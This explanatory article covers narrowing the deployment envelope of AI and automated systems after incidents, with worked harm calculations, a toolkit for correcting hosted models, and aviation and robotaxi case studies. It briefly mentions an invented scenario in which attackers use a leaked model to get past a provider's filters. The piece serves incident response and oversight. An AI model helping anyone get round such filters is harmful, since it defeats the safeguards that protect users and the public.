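# Shrinking the deployment envelope as a response to AI incidents

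## What a deployment envelope is and what shrinking it changes

A deployment envelope is the set of conditions, users, tasks and permissions within which an AI system may operate. For a robotaxi, it covers roads, speeds and weather. For a language model, it covers who may use the model, for what purposes, and which tools it may call. A restriction is a deliberate narrowing of this set after an incident, made by the operator or a regulator, that lets the system keep running in what remains. Widening means later letting the system back into the excluded conditions, or into new ones.

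Restricting a system's use is a middle course between two more familiar responses, withdrawing the system and repairing it. A restriction is usually quicker than a repair, because an operator can keep the system out of the situations where it failed before anyone fully understands the failure. It also preserves more of the service than a withdrawal, but it does not fix the fault.

### From aircraft to AI systems

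The word "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Engineers express load as a load factor, the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight, which rises in a tight turn or when the pilot pulls out of a dive. For large airplanes, *Flight maneuvering envelope* (1964), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the manufacturer to show that the structure is strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the envelope's boundary. The same boundary also sets the structural operating limitations that the pilot has to respect.

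Flight testers also use the word more narrowly, for the part of the design range that they have already flown successfully. A new aircraft starts with almost no envelope in this sense, and the test team extends it in small steps, a process called envelope expansion. NASA (2026) planned to fly its experimental supersonic jet, the X-59, at about 230 mph at 12,000 feet and then 260 mph at 20,000 feet on its second flight, with a final target of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet. *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the aircraft first reached that target on June 12, 2026. On earlier flights, NASA had deliberately vibrated the structure to find its flutter limits, among other checks. A test team treats any combination of speed and altitude it has not yet cleared as outside the envelope, whatever the design calculations predict.

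The counterpart in automated driving is the operational design domain (ODD), usually defined as the set of operating conditions in which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, takes this definition from an international standard. The conditions include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road. A car that could drive itself anywhere would have an unlimited ODD. Every system below that level has a boundary, and ISO (2023), the international standards body, has published a taxonomy and a format for describing it.

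The idea has already spread beyond cars. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) quotes a definition from EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, that applies the ODD to any machine-learning component within a larger system. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed ODDs for AI systems in general, with categories such as application and users instead of road type and rainfall. She argues that most audits of AI examine general properties of a model without asking where anyone will use it. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess the risk of all of them together. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements, rather than certifying a generic vehicle as safe at everything.

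*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* points out that a complete ODD would need a full specification of the task, and that developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write one. The paper notes that engineers can still set system-level limits on variables such as position, speed and weather. Something similar probably holds for language models. A provider cannot list every kind of safe prompt, but it can list which accounts have access and which tools the model may use.

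For an AI system of any kind, then, an envelope has several dimensions along which somebody can narrow it:

- Conditions are the circumstances around the system, such as heavy rain for a car or an unfamiliar language for a chatbot.
- Users are the people or organisations with access, so that a provider might keep a capable hacking tool for vetted security teams.
- Tasks are the kinds of work allowed, as when a hospital lets a model draft letters and forbids it to suggest doses.
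- Permissions are the actions open to the system, and an agent might be free to read a mailbox but not to send from it.
- Scale is the number of vehicles, copies or requests running at once.

### What a restriction does to expected harm

A simple formula separates what a restriction changes from what it leaves alone. Divide the envelope into conditions, and write *c* for any one of them. Exposure, *E*, is how much the system operates in that condition, counted in miles, hours, requests or actions. The failure rate, *p*, is the number of failures per unit of exposure, and the severity, *s*, is the average harm per failure. Expected harm is then the sum over all conditions:

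$$H = \sum_c E_c \times p_c \times s_c$$

The last two factors are standard in safety engineering, where, according to Khlaaf, risk is the probability of a hazard multiplied by its severity. Splitting the sum by condition matters because failure rates can differ enormously between conditions.

Suppose a robotaxi company drives a million miles a month, and its cars drive poorly through freeway construction. After a crash, the company bars them from freeway work zones. The numbers below are invented, and severity is in arbitrary units.

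| Condition | Miles a month, before | Miles a month, restricted | Failures per million miles, before and after | Severity per failure | Expected harm, before | Expected harm, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 900,000 | 900,000 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Open freeway | 90,000 | 90,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Freeway work zones | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

Total expected harm falls from 12.7 to 2.9, a cut of about 77%, while the company gives up about 1% of its miles. The remaining 200 miles represent driving by cars that enter a work zone despite the ban. Halving the whole fleet would have halved the service and cut the harm only to 6.35. A targeted restriction can therefore prevent more harm with less lost service, but only if the company picks the right row.

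The restriction does not change the failure rates. A car that strays into a work zone is as dangerous as it was on the day of the crash, and if the company lifts the restriction with nothing else changed, expected harm goes back to 12.7. If the company instead repaired the software and brought failures in work zones down from 100 to 5 per million miles, it could keep all 10,000 of those miles, and total harm would be 3.2. For that month the two responses are nearly equal. Their results diverge as soon as exposure grows, because the repaired car's lower failure rate applies to every additional mile.

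In practice, as Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, engineers cannot find and correct the line of code where a neural network went wrong, as they would with a conventional bug. They retrain the network, which can also change the rates in other rows, possibly upwards.

Wiesbrock's paper also gives a reason for caution when reading figures after a restriction, because measured accuracy depends on the mix of inputs. His example is an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%. With the proportions reversed, the same classifier scores 86%, and with the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about three to four, it scores 90.7%. A restriction changes the mix on purpose. In the robotaxi example, the company's overall failure rate drops by a third, from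 2.9 to 1.9 per million miles, and the company could present that in a press release as better driving, even though the cars drive no better than before.

How finely to divide the conditions is partly a matter of judgment. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep subdividing until the failure rate is probably the same for any two cases in a class. He concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically for a realistic domain, but holds that a rough division is better than none. A coarse division can hide large differences, however. If the table put all freeway driving in one row, the failure rate would be about 11 per million miles, which matches neither the rate on the open road nor the rate in work zones. Finer classes also account for measures that at first seem to act on severity. A speed limit, for instance, moves miles from a class of fast driving, where crashes do great harm, to a class of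 slow driving, where they do less.

The weakest input is *p*. Khlaaf calls estimating the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She also stresses that software failures are systematic. A software fault causes a failure whenever its trigger occurs, whereas a metal part breaks at random after some number of hours of use. On that view, a failure rate mostly measures how often the trigger occurs in a given condition, and people who look for the trigger, as some users of language models do, can push the rate far above anything in past records. This is another reason operators adjust exposure first. They can count it and often set it directly, but they may know the failure rate only to within a factor of ten or worse.

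### Three domains that people confuse

Discussions of restrictions often confuse three sets of conditions: those a system is designed for, those it is allowed to run in, and those it actually encounters. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. The FAME taxonomy lists "current operational domain" and "target operational domain" as synonyms of the operational design domain (ODD), while ISO defines all three separately.

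In ISO's scheme, the ODD is a specification of the system. The target operational domain is the real-world environment in which people expect the system to work, and it may include conditions outside the ODD. The current operational domain is whatever surrounds the vehicle at a given moment. ISO is inconsistent about whether the target domain or the ODD is larger. It first says the target domain will often be larger, then that the ODD can generally be expected to be larger, and concludes that either is possible. ISO is firmer that no written ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet, so the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD. That manoeuvre should bring it to a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop.

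The permitted domain is separate because an operator or an authority sets it, and it can change overnight with no change to the machine. In April 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that let it limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed and weather conditions when public safety requires it, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). On November 11, 2026, the DMV used its permit powers to bar the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The bar is to last until Waymo corrects the problems, as KQED reported in *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026).

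A restriction changes only the permitted domain. Waymo's engineers had designed for freeways before November 11, and the order did not undo their work. An order also doesn't change conditions on the road, so a car on a permitted street can still come upon a road crew that no map shows. The permitted domain can also be larger than the one the system was designed for, as happens when a company sells a model for "any task" after testing it on a few dozen. In that case, a restriction may only reduce the permitted domain to what the evidence already supported.

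### Who is able to shrink an envelope

Not everyone who releases an AI system can restrict it afterwards. A fleet owner has the most control, because it plans the vehicles' routes and can check in its own records whether they stayed where they should. After the California order, Waymo stopped all freeway driving in the United States, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). Customers did not have to install or agree to anything for the change to take effect.

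The provider of a hosted model is in nearly as good a position. Every request runs on the provider's own servers, so the provider can close accounts, switch off a tool, or refuse a class of tasks. The main complication is that other businesses may have built products on the model and signed contracts for it. *Deployment Corrections*, a framework by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for responding to incidents with advanced models, therefore recommends that developers establish with their downstream users in advance that they may take such steps.

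A manufacturer has much less control over a product it has already sold, because the customer now owns it. If the product is online, the manufacturer may be able to send an update that disables a function in certain conditions. If it is offline or the owner declines the update, the manufacturer can do little more than issue a warning or a recall. The deployment envelope then shrinks only as individual owners respond, and some units may never change.

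The publisher of downloadable weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, cannot usefully shrink the envelope. It can take down the download page and attach stricter terms to the next version, but the copies already downloaded run on other people's computers. *Deployment Corrections* excludes open-source models from its scope for this reason and calls the restrictions it discusses "largely unenforceable" for them. A company that hosts such a model for its customers can restrict its own service, but this doesn't affect anyone else who has a copy.

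So a developer's choice of how to release a system largely determines how far it can later restrict that system in response to an incident. The first recommendation in *Deployment Corrections* is therefore that developers of the most advanced models keep control over access to them. The choice also limits regulators, because an order to restrict a system works only if the recipient has the technical means to obey it.

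Anyone who does have those means faces four questions. How should they define the new domain when they may have only one incident and a guess at its cause? How can they enforce it so that exposure in the excluded conditions falls to near zero? Does the restriction contain the risk, or does the activity move elsewhere and cause harm there? And what would justify widening the domain again, given that there will be no new record of the system operating in the excluded conditions?

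## Choosing between a restriction, a full stop and a fix

Before deciding which conditions to exclude, an operator has to decide whether a restriction is the right response. It could instead leave the system running and watch it more closely, suspend the whole service, or repair the fault at once. It usually has to choose while the cause is still in doubt. The choice is rarely final, and an operator may well stop everything for a day, restart most of the service under a restriction, and install a repair a month later.

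### The first hours and days

Engineers should save the evidence before they respond, because almost any response alters the system under investigation. If they roll a model back to an earlier version, they may no longer be able to reproduce the failure. They should copy the logs, note the exact versions of the model and its filters, and keep the full sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls. For a vehicle, they need the sensor recordings, the map and the software version. Some of this evidence may never have been recorded. Ordinary security monitoring misses signs such as unusual output patterns, according to Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, and privacy settings that limit logging reduce the record further. Microsoft advises companies to resolve the conflict between privacy and logging before an incident.

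Choosing between these responses should not delay containment. Microsoft recommends that a team block known bad inputs, switch on filters or restrict access within the first hour, without waiting for a root cause. Over the first 24 hours, the team extends those measures to variants of the same problem, and over the following days or weeks it repairs the fault at its source. A watch period follows each stage, because a system with random outputs can pass a test and still be faulty. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

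To design a restriction, investigators only need to find the conditions that the failure depends on, which is less work than a full diagnosis. They can replay the incident and change one circumstance at a time, such as the rain, the speed or the tool that an AI agent had open. They can also search the records of ordinary operation for the same circumstances. If a company's self-driving cars have made ten thousand uneventful trips in heavy rain, rain alone probably didn't cause the crash.

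Closer monitoring alone does not reduce exposure, so it suits rare, mild failures or alarms that may be false. An immediate repair makes sense when engineers understand the fault and can test the change quickly, as with an incorrectly set permission. A hurried repair to a model can introduce new faults, so many operators will want to restrict or suspend it first.

### The toolkit for hosted models

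*Deployment Corrections* (2023) sorts the available measures into five types. It mostly discusses preparation for all five together, so the last column of the table below lists the preparation that matters most for each type.

| Type of correction | Examples | What the provider needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain accounts, or admit only an approved list | A way to identify users, including the customers of its customers, and a list of essential users |
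| Frequency of use | Cap prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of applications | Usage meters, and exemptions for customers such as emergency services |
| Capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take into account, switch off customers' retraining, limit autonomy | Tested filters and switches, and a record of which products depend on each feature |
| Use cases | Forbid high-stakes applications, remove tools such as web browsing, offer a narrower model | Terms of use, and checks on who the customers are and what they do |
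| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut power to its servers, or destroy it | Fallback systems, contracts that allow a shutdown, and someone with authority to order it at any hour |

A provider can combine these, for example by letting outside auditors retrain a model while denying that feature to everyone else. The framework suggests a low threshold for gentle measures such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown, since false alarms are costly. Some responses should be automatic, because a person can't take back a dangerous answer that a user has already read, but others need human judgment, because nobody will have foreseen every kind of failure. The framework's example for who may decide is the Toyota production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord.

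Shutdown does the most damage to customers, and in some industries people could die if service were interrupted. Under the framework, providers should therefore agree in advance with safety-critical customers on a fallback, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams illustrate the framework with three invented incidents, including one that leads to a restriction and one that leads to a full stop. In one, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes agents practical, and people use them for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. The company restores the old limit, exempts a few essential customers, and raises it again some months later. In the other, attackers use a leaked model to get past a company's filters. The company considers serving only approved customers but withdraws the model because it decides the attackers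 could hack into those accounts too.

In the third case, users receive answers that have nothing to do with their questions, and an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a small approved group. About 15% of that group's requests still get unrelated answers. The staff conclude that someone has hacked the system, and the team leader shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep. They later find that the model itself was responsible. The staff did learn from the partial restriction that excluding other users did not contain the failure, because it continued at a similar rate among the approved group.

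*Deployment Corrections* is an early paper, written when few companies had responded to a serious incident with a model on which many other products depended. It describes the response as a race to eliminate the root cause with high confidence. Later guidance from Microsoft cautions that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect, because the behaviour can arise from training data, retrieved documents and the user's context together. An operator who plans to restrict a model "until we know the cause" may therefore have no end point for the restriction. Microsoft also measures readiness by whether a team can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident.

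Guidance on severity has also become more formal. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that define four severity levels and ten categories of incident for generative AI. Microsoft advises judging severity by who is affected and in what setting, so that wrong medical advice counts as more severe than a wrong answer in a quiz.

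Third, companies now face reporting deadlines while they are still investigating. Zhang and colleagues list 24 hours in California for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. A company may have to report an incident to the authorities before it understands what happened, so it would do well to separate what it observed from what it infers.

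### When a restriction is enough

Four factors favour a restriction over a full stop or a fix: the failure depends on identifiable conditions, the system or its operator can detect them in time, the remaining service is worth having, and a fix will take a while. A rough calculation shows how the first three trade off against each other.

Let *D* be the harm that the fault would cause per day if nothing changed. Let *V* be the daily value of the service that a restriction would preserve, including the harm it avoids by not cutting off people who rely on it. Let *q* be the probability that the failure really depends on the conditions the operator plans to exclude, and *L* the leakage, the share of excluded activity that still takes place. If the operator is right about the conditions, a fraction *L* of the harm remains. If the operator is wrong, suppose that all of it remains. A restriction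 then does better than a full stop when:

$$V > D \times [1 - q(1 - L)]$$

With *q* at 90% and leakage at 2%, the remaining service must be worth about 12% of *D*. Perfect enforcement would lower that figure to 10%, while raising *q* to 98% would lower it to 4%. Until an operator is quite sure which conditions matter, it gains more from investigating them than from tightening the boundary.

The repair time drops out of the formula because a restriction and a stop would both last until the repair is ready. Repair time still matters when a repair is close. If engineers can fix and test the system by tonight, the operator loses only a few hours of service by stopping, and nobody has to design and check a boundary.

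The arguments for a full stop fit into the same formula. If the cause is unknown, *q* is usually low. If the harm is severe, *D* may be larger than any plausible *V*, and the estimate of *D* could easily be too small by a factor of ten. Doubt about the operator's account makes every term less reliable. A regulator often depends on the operator for the logs, the suspected cause and the promise to enforce the restriction, and the operator loses money whenever the system is idle. If outsiders can't check that account, they have good reason to insist on a stop even when the operator's own figures favour a restriction.

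### The Lockheed Electra, 1960

The Electra was a four-engine propeller airliner that entered service in January 1959. That September one lost its left wing over Texas, and on March 17, 1960, another lost its right wing over Indiana, according to the FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra*. The two crashes killed 97 people. Three days after the second, the US regulator, then called the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), cut the aircraft's maximum normal cruising speed from 324 knots to 275. On March 25 it cut the limit again, to 225 knots.

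The FAA made the second cut because both aircraft seemed to have been flying at or near 275 knots when they broke up, according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1961) on the Indiana crash. The Board, which investigated accidents independently of the FAA, later put that aircraft's speed at about 260 knots, which the first limit would have allowed.

The FAA also told crews to leave the autopilot off and ordered airlines to inspect all 115 Electras in service within 30 days. Time's *Boosting the Safety Margin* reported that the planes would have to cruise 105 mph slower than normal, and that airlines would have to change their schedules and might drop the aircraft from some routes.

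At this stage nobody knew why the wings had come off. On April 12 the Board unanimously recommended grounding Electras, and the FAA's administrator, Elwood Quesada, refused. The Press' *Electras in America* (1960) reported that the Board wanted to ground every Electra, but the FAA's official chronology (2022) limits the recommendation to aircraft not inspected since the Indiana crash, so the disagreement was narrower than the 1960 report suggests. By April 25 the FAA had announced that airlines had inspected every Electra in domestic service and found them safe.

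Lockheed announced its explanation on May 12. A spinning propeller is a gyroscope, so when turbulence pushes it one way, it swings at right angles to the push and starts to wobble. The wobble normally circles about five times a second, and a stiff engine mounting damps it. If damage has weakened the mounting, the wobble grows and slows to about three cycles a second, close to the wing's natural frequencies, and the propeller then makes the wing shake. The Civil Aeronautics Board reported that in wind-tunnel tests the motion could become catastrophic within 20 to 40 seconds.

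Speed turned out to be a good variable to restrict. With an undamaged mounting, the wobble could not make the wing oscillate dangerously below 120% of the aircraft's design dive speed. With about half the mounting's stiffness gone, it could do so at cruising speed. The inspections look less useful in hindsight, because they concentrated on the inside of the wings and on the tail's elevators. The FAA now attributes the crashes to engine mounts broken in hard landings, damage that ordinary walk-round checks could not reveal. Grounding each aircraft only until it had been inspected might therefore have returned a damaged one to service.

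Quesada did not need the right diagnosis, because flying slower reduces the loads on a wing under many possible explanations. The relevant *q* was therefore the chance that speed mattered, which was much higher than the chance that anyone had guessed the mechanism. Pilots could also see the boundary on their airspeed indicators.

The safety record under the limit supports Quesada's decision less than it seems to. No Electra broke up in this way during the restriction, which lasted nearly a year. But at the earlier rate of two such crashes in 14 months, there was roughly a one in four or five chance of seeing none in that time even if the limit had no effect. When an Electra crashed at Boston in October 1960, people again demanded a grounding. The FAA attributed that crash to birds in the engines, and Quesada again refused. He lifted the limit only after Lockheed had strengthened the mounts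 and wings and test pilots had flown the improved aircraft for 100 hours, once with a deliberately weakened mount, as Time reported. No Electra has since crashed from the structural problem that led to the limit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

The 737 MAX is a case in which no useful boundary was available. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On November 7, the Federal Aviation Administration issued a directive that pointed crews to existing procedures for an unwanted nose-down movement, according to the House Transportation Committee (2019). This interim measure did not restrict where or how the aircraft flew, so it left exposure unchanged and relied on pilots to keep the fault from causing a crash.

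By early December the FAA had estimated that the fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody corrected the fault, as Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reported. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the agency had also concluded that 99 crews in 100 could follow the directive and react within ten seconds. (MCAS is the flight-control software that pushed the nose down.) The estimate averages about one accident every three years, which may have made it seem that there was time for a repair. On that average, the chance of a crash in the next 14 weeks was about 9%, though the estimate assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft.

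The second crash came 14 weeks later, on March 10, 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX went down six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board. Some FAA engineers in Seattle recommended a grounding because the two accidents looked alike. West Hawaii Today's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) reports that one of them drafted an estimate that the risk was more than 13 times what the agency's guidelines allowed, which an official said implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. That works out to about five times the yearly rate in the December analysis. The draft never went through management review because it lacked detailed flight data, and FAA officials chose to wait for more.

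The FAA waited until March 13, 2019, to ground the Boeing 737 Max. By then Canada and some 40 other countries had barred the aircraft, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. The grounding order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), said that new information from the wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, along with refined satellite tracking, suggested a "possibility of a shared cause". The order let aircraft already in the air finish their flights and allowed special permits to move empty aircraft or test repairs.

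The evidence on March 13 was thin, but it counted heavily against a restriction. Both aircraft had crashed within minutes of take-off, which no restriction could exclude without ending the service. The only interim measure available had already been in force for four months when the second aircraft crashed. The engineer's draft estimate put the expected deaths from another 60 days of flying at more than 40.

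On the same estimate, the chance of another crash during the three days the FAA waited was about 1.4%, and lower in practice because other countries had already stopped flying the aircraft. The more serious mistake was probably in the autumn, when the agency relied on an untested assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

The 737 MAX did not carry passengers again until late 2020. By then, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the FAA, Boeing and outside reviewers had identified seven safety issues that contributed to the two accidents. Boeing had also changed the software to rely on two flight control computers at once. In March 2019, nobody could have written a flight restriction that avoided all seven issues.

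### A decision procedure

An operator or regulator could work through the choice in this order:

1. Save the logs, versions and recordings, and take the fastest containment step available within the hour, even a crude one.
2. Consider the worst plausible repeat of the failure. If it is mild and rare, monitor. If it is severe and nobody can name a condition that it depends on, suspend the service.
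3. If engineers understand the fault and can repair and test it about as fast as they could set up a boundary, pause the service and repair it.
4. Otherwise, list the rival explanations and look for a restriction that would work under most of them, as the Electra's speed limit did.
5. Check that the system or its operator can detect the excluded condition before entering it. If they can't, exclude a broader condition that they can detect, such as all freeways instead of freeway work zones.
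6. Estimate *V*, *D*, *q* and *L*, then repeat the sum with *D* ten times larger. Have someone outside the company check the facts behind *q*. If the restriction wins only on the hopeful figures, stop the service.
7. Before restarting, write down which event would turn the restriction into a full stop, and who will order it. A similar failure inside the permitted conditions should be enough.

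## Drawing the new boundary from what the incident showed

Once an operator has chosen a restriction, it has to turn its account of the failure into a rule that a dispatcher or a computer can apply. Suppose a robotaxi drives into a flooded underpass at nine on a wet evening and stalls in half a metre of water. The instruction "stay out of floods" is too vague to apply, because it doesn't specify how to recognise a flood before the car is in it.

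### Listing the conditions

Investigators should first write down all the circumstances of the incident, including those that look irrelevant. For road vehicles, the ISO standard on operational design domains (ODDs) provides a checklist that sorts conditions into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | In the underpass case |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road type, lanes, edges, surface, junctions, special and temporary structures | Underpass, two lanes, water on the surface |
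| Environmental conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light, connectivity | Heavy rain, darkness, good phone signal |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the automated vehicle itself | Light traffic, car moving at 50 km/h |

Scenery includes anything that stays in place, even if parts of it move, as with a drawbridge. The ISO standard drew on an earlier British specification, BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), which engineers know as PAS 1883. BSI, the British standards body, withdrew that version in March 2025. Its replacement, *PAS 1883:2025*, explains how to apply the ISO standard and adds examples and more detail on the grammar of an ODD description.

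Road authorities have made more detailed lists of road conditions. A presentation published by Traficom (2023), the Finnish transport agency, separates puddles from heavy flooding that is "potentially impassable to low-profile vehicles". An operator would still have to decide what water depth that means for its own cars.

The ISO standard leaves out several things an operator needs after an incident. It doesn't cover how to monitor each attribute. It deals with the vehicle's internal condition only in an optional annex, although a worn sensor or a new software version may have contributed to the incident. It also distinguishes an ODD from a scenario, which adds events and changing behaviour. If a crash began when a van swerved, the operator can't exclude swerving vans from the ODD, so it has to exclude a condition that tends to accompany them, such as dense traffic.

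### Separating cause from coincidence

Most of the conditions in the underpass probably had nothing to do with the failure. How common each one is in the fleet's ordinary driving is a rough guide to which ones mattered. If 40% of that driving is after dark, a failure unrelated to darkness would still have a 40% chance of happening at night, so there is little reason to suspect darkness. There is more reason to suspect heavy rain if it accounts for only 1% of driving, because its presence would be a much bigger coincidence.

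This method becomes unreliable when the checklist is long. If 50 independent conditions are each present 2% of the time, at least one will be present by chance 64% of the time, so an investigator looking for something unusual will usually find it. The operator therefore also needs a plausible mechanism or a replay of the incident. For example, deep water would have stalled the car at noon too, and rain matters only because it floods underpasses.

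The real cause is then the depth of the water, but a camera can detect only the surface. CEDR (2022), the association of European road directors, lists other conditions that a vehicle's sensors cannot detect directly, including fog beyond the line of sight, planned road works and black ice. The operator needs outside information or a proxy for all of these. For the underpass, it could use rain gauges, official flood warnings, or a map of places that have flooded before.

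ISO calls for objective boundaries, and "heavy rain" is too vague to be one. A usable rule might ban trips through the 40 listed underpasses while the nearest gauge shows more than 10 mm of rain in the past hour, and for three hours afterwards. Anyone with the map and the gauge readings can check whether the fleet complied, and engineers can write tests for values above and below each number.

### How much service to give up

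A wider rule prevents more failures, but each additional failure prevented usually requires giving up more service. Suppose the robotaxi company reviews 10,000 operating hours and finds 20 encounters with flooded roads. It considers three rules, each of which includes everything in the one before, and would enforce any of them perfectly. These numbers are invented.

| Rule | When the company suspends service | Hours excluded | Encounters prevented | Extra hours lost per further encounter prevented |
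|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | During an official flood warning | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| B | Also during heavy rain | 600 | 17 | About 71 |
| C | Also during any other rain | 1,500 | 19 | 450 |

The last column matters most. Moving from rule B to rule C would give up another 900 hours of service to prevent two more encounters, or 450 hours for each. Rule C's average is only 79 hours per encounter prevented, close to the 71 for the step from A to B, because it includes the encounters that rule B already prevents. If the company values avoiding an encounter at 200 hours of service, it should choose rule B. It should prefer rule C only if it values avoiding one at more than 450 hours, as it might if passengers could drown.

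The case for rule C also rests on the thinnest data. Two encounters in 900 hours are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of one encounter per about 125 to 3,700 hours. For rule A, the range is one per about 5 to 21 hours. A company can therefore adopt rule A with some confidence after a bad month, while it collects more data on light rain.

The twentieth encounter comes from a burst water main on a dry day, so no weather rule would have prevented it. The company needs a different attribute, such as reports from the water utility or the car's ability to recognise standing water.

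### Adding a safety margin

Even with the right attribute, a boundary set exactly at the point of danger is too generous. Measurements have errors, conditions change while the vehicle is out, and the vehicle needs time to get somewhere safe. For a condition such as rain, the operator can set the limit at

$$X_{\text{limit}} = X_{\text{max}} - e - r \times t$$

where *X*max is the heaviest rain the car can handle, *e* is the possible error in the gauge, *r* is how fast the rain can intensify, and *t* is how long the car needs to reach a minimal risk condition. If the car can handle 20 mm an hour, the gauge may be wrong by 3, and the rain can intensify by 1 mm an hour every minute, then a car that needs six minutes to get off the road should stop accepting trips at 11 mm an hour. A car that needs 12 minutes should stop at 5. Faster exits therefore save service as well as reducing risk.

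The car may also be unsafe for a while after conditions change. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives the example of a car following another on a German motorway, where drivers learn to keep a gap in metres of half their speed in km/h, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. When rain starts, that gap may no longer be enough, and the car needs time to fall back. The researchers check whether the car could still stop if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and how long it will take to restore a safe gap. If either result falls outside a set threshold, the car should make a fail-safe manoeuvre.

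Aircraft engineers conventionally use a 15% airspeed margin for flutter, but a robotaxi company has to work out its own margins for rain or darkness. An incident shows only one set of conditions in which the system failed, and even those may be uncertain. The Electra's first speed limit, for example, was probably higher than the speed at which the second aircraft broke up.

### Limiting the consequences instead

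The rules for flooded roads are meant to keep the car away from the hazard. An operator can also accept that a failure may happen and restrict the system to places where the failure would do less harm. This is useful when nobody can observe the cause in advance.

The US military took this approach with the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. On November 29, 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off Yakushima, Japan, killing all eight people on board. The military grounded the fleet and let it fly again in March 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025) cites news reports that, by May, all variants had to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable diversion airfield.

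A gear in the left gearbox had broken up, probably because of an inclusion, a speck of impurity that weakens the steel. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that existing inspections cannot find these specks, so the military could not exclude aircraft with flawed gears. But a cracking gear may shed metal chips into the oil, and detectors then alert the crew. The crew off Japan flew for 49 minutes after the first alert. Had it turned for the nearest airfield at once, it would have had about 19 minutes to spare. Under the new rules, crews had to land as soon as practical after one alert, whereas earlier advice had allowed three.

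Ground tests after the crash showed that the same kind of gear could fail catastrophically in as little as five minutes. The 30-minute margin would therefore have covered the known accident but not the fastest failure in the tests. At its maximum cruising speed of 255 knots, the Osprey covers about 130 nautical miles in 30 minutes and about 21 in five. A five-minute rule would have ruled out many of the missions for which the military bought the aircraft.

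The alerts were also poor evidence of a cracked gear. The Air Current found that inclusions accounted for only 2% of gearbox removals due to chips between 2019 and 2023. Investigators partly blamed the pilot in Japan for not diverting sooner, but pilots might understandably carry on after warnings like these. A rule that limits consequences relies on somebody acting promptly on an alarm that usually means something less serious.

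The rule affected some operators much more than others. The Navy had bought its version of the Osprey to carry people and cargo up to 1,150 nautical miles to aircraft carriers, and Breaking Defense (2024) reported that it effectively could not do that job under the restriction. The Navy kept its older C-2 Greyhounds flying instead. According to Breaking Defense's *V-22 will fly with restrictions until 2026* (2025), the programme manager, Colonel Robert Hurst, said the limits had "by and large" not affected Marine operations. Japan kept flying its Ospreys unrestricted, as Yamaguchi (2024) reported in *Japan says its Ospreys will keep flying unrestricted despite US qualms*.

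### Restricting by the age of a part

In November 2024 an inclusion broke a different gear in another Osprey as it was about to touch down in New Mexico. The aircraft landed safely. After a pause in flying, NAVAIR (2024), the Navy command responsible for the aircraft, placed extra limits on gearboxes that had flown fewer than a certain number of hours. Gearboxes above that number could fly under the March rules. NAVAIR kept the number and the limits secret for security reasons.

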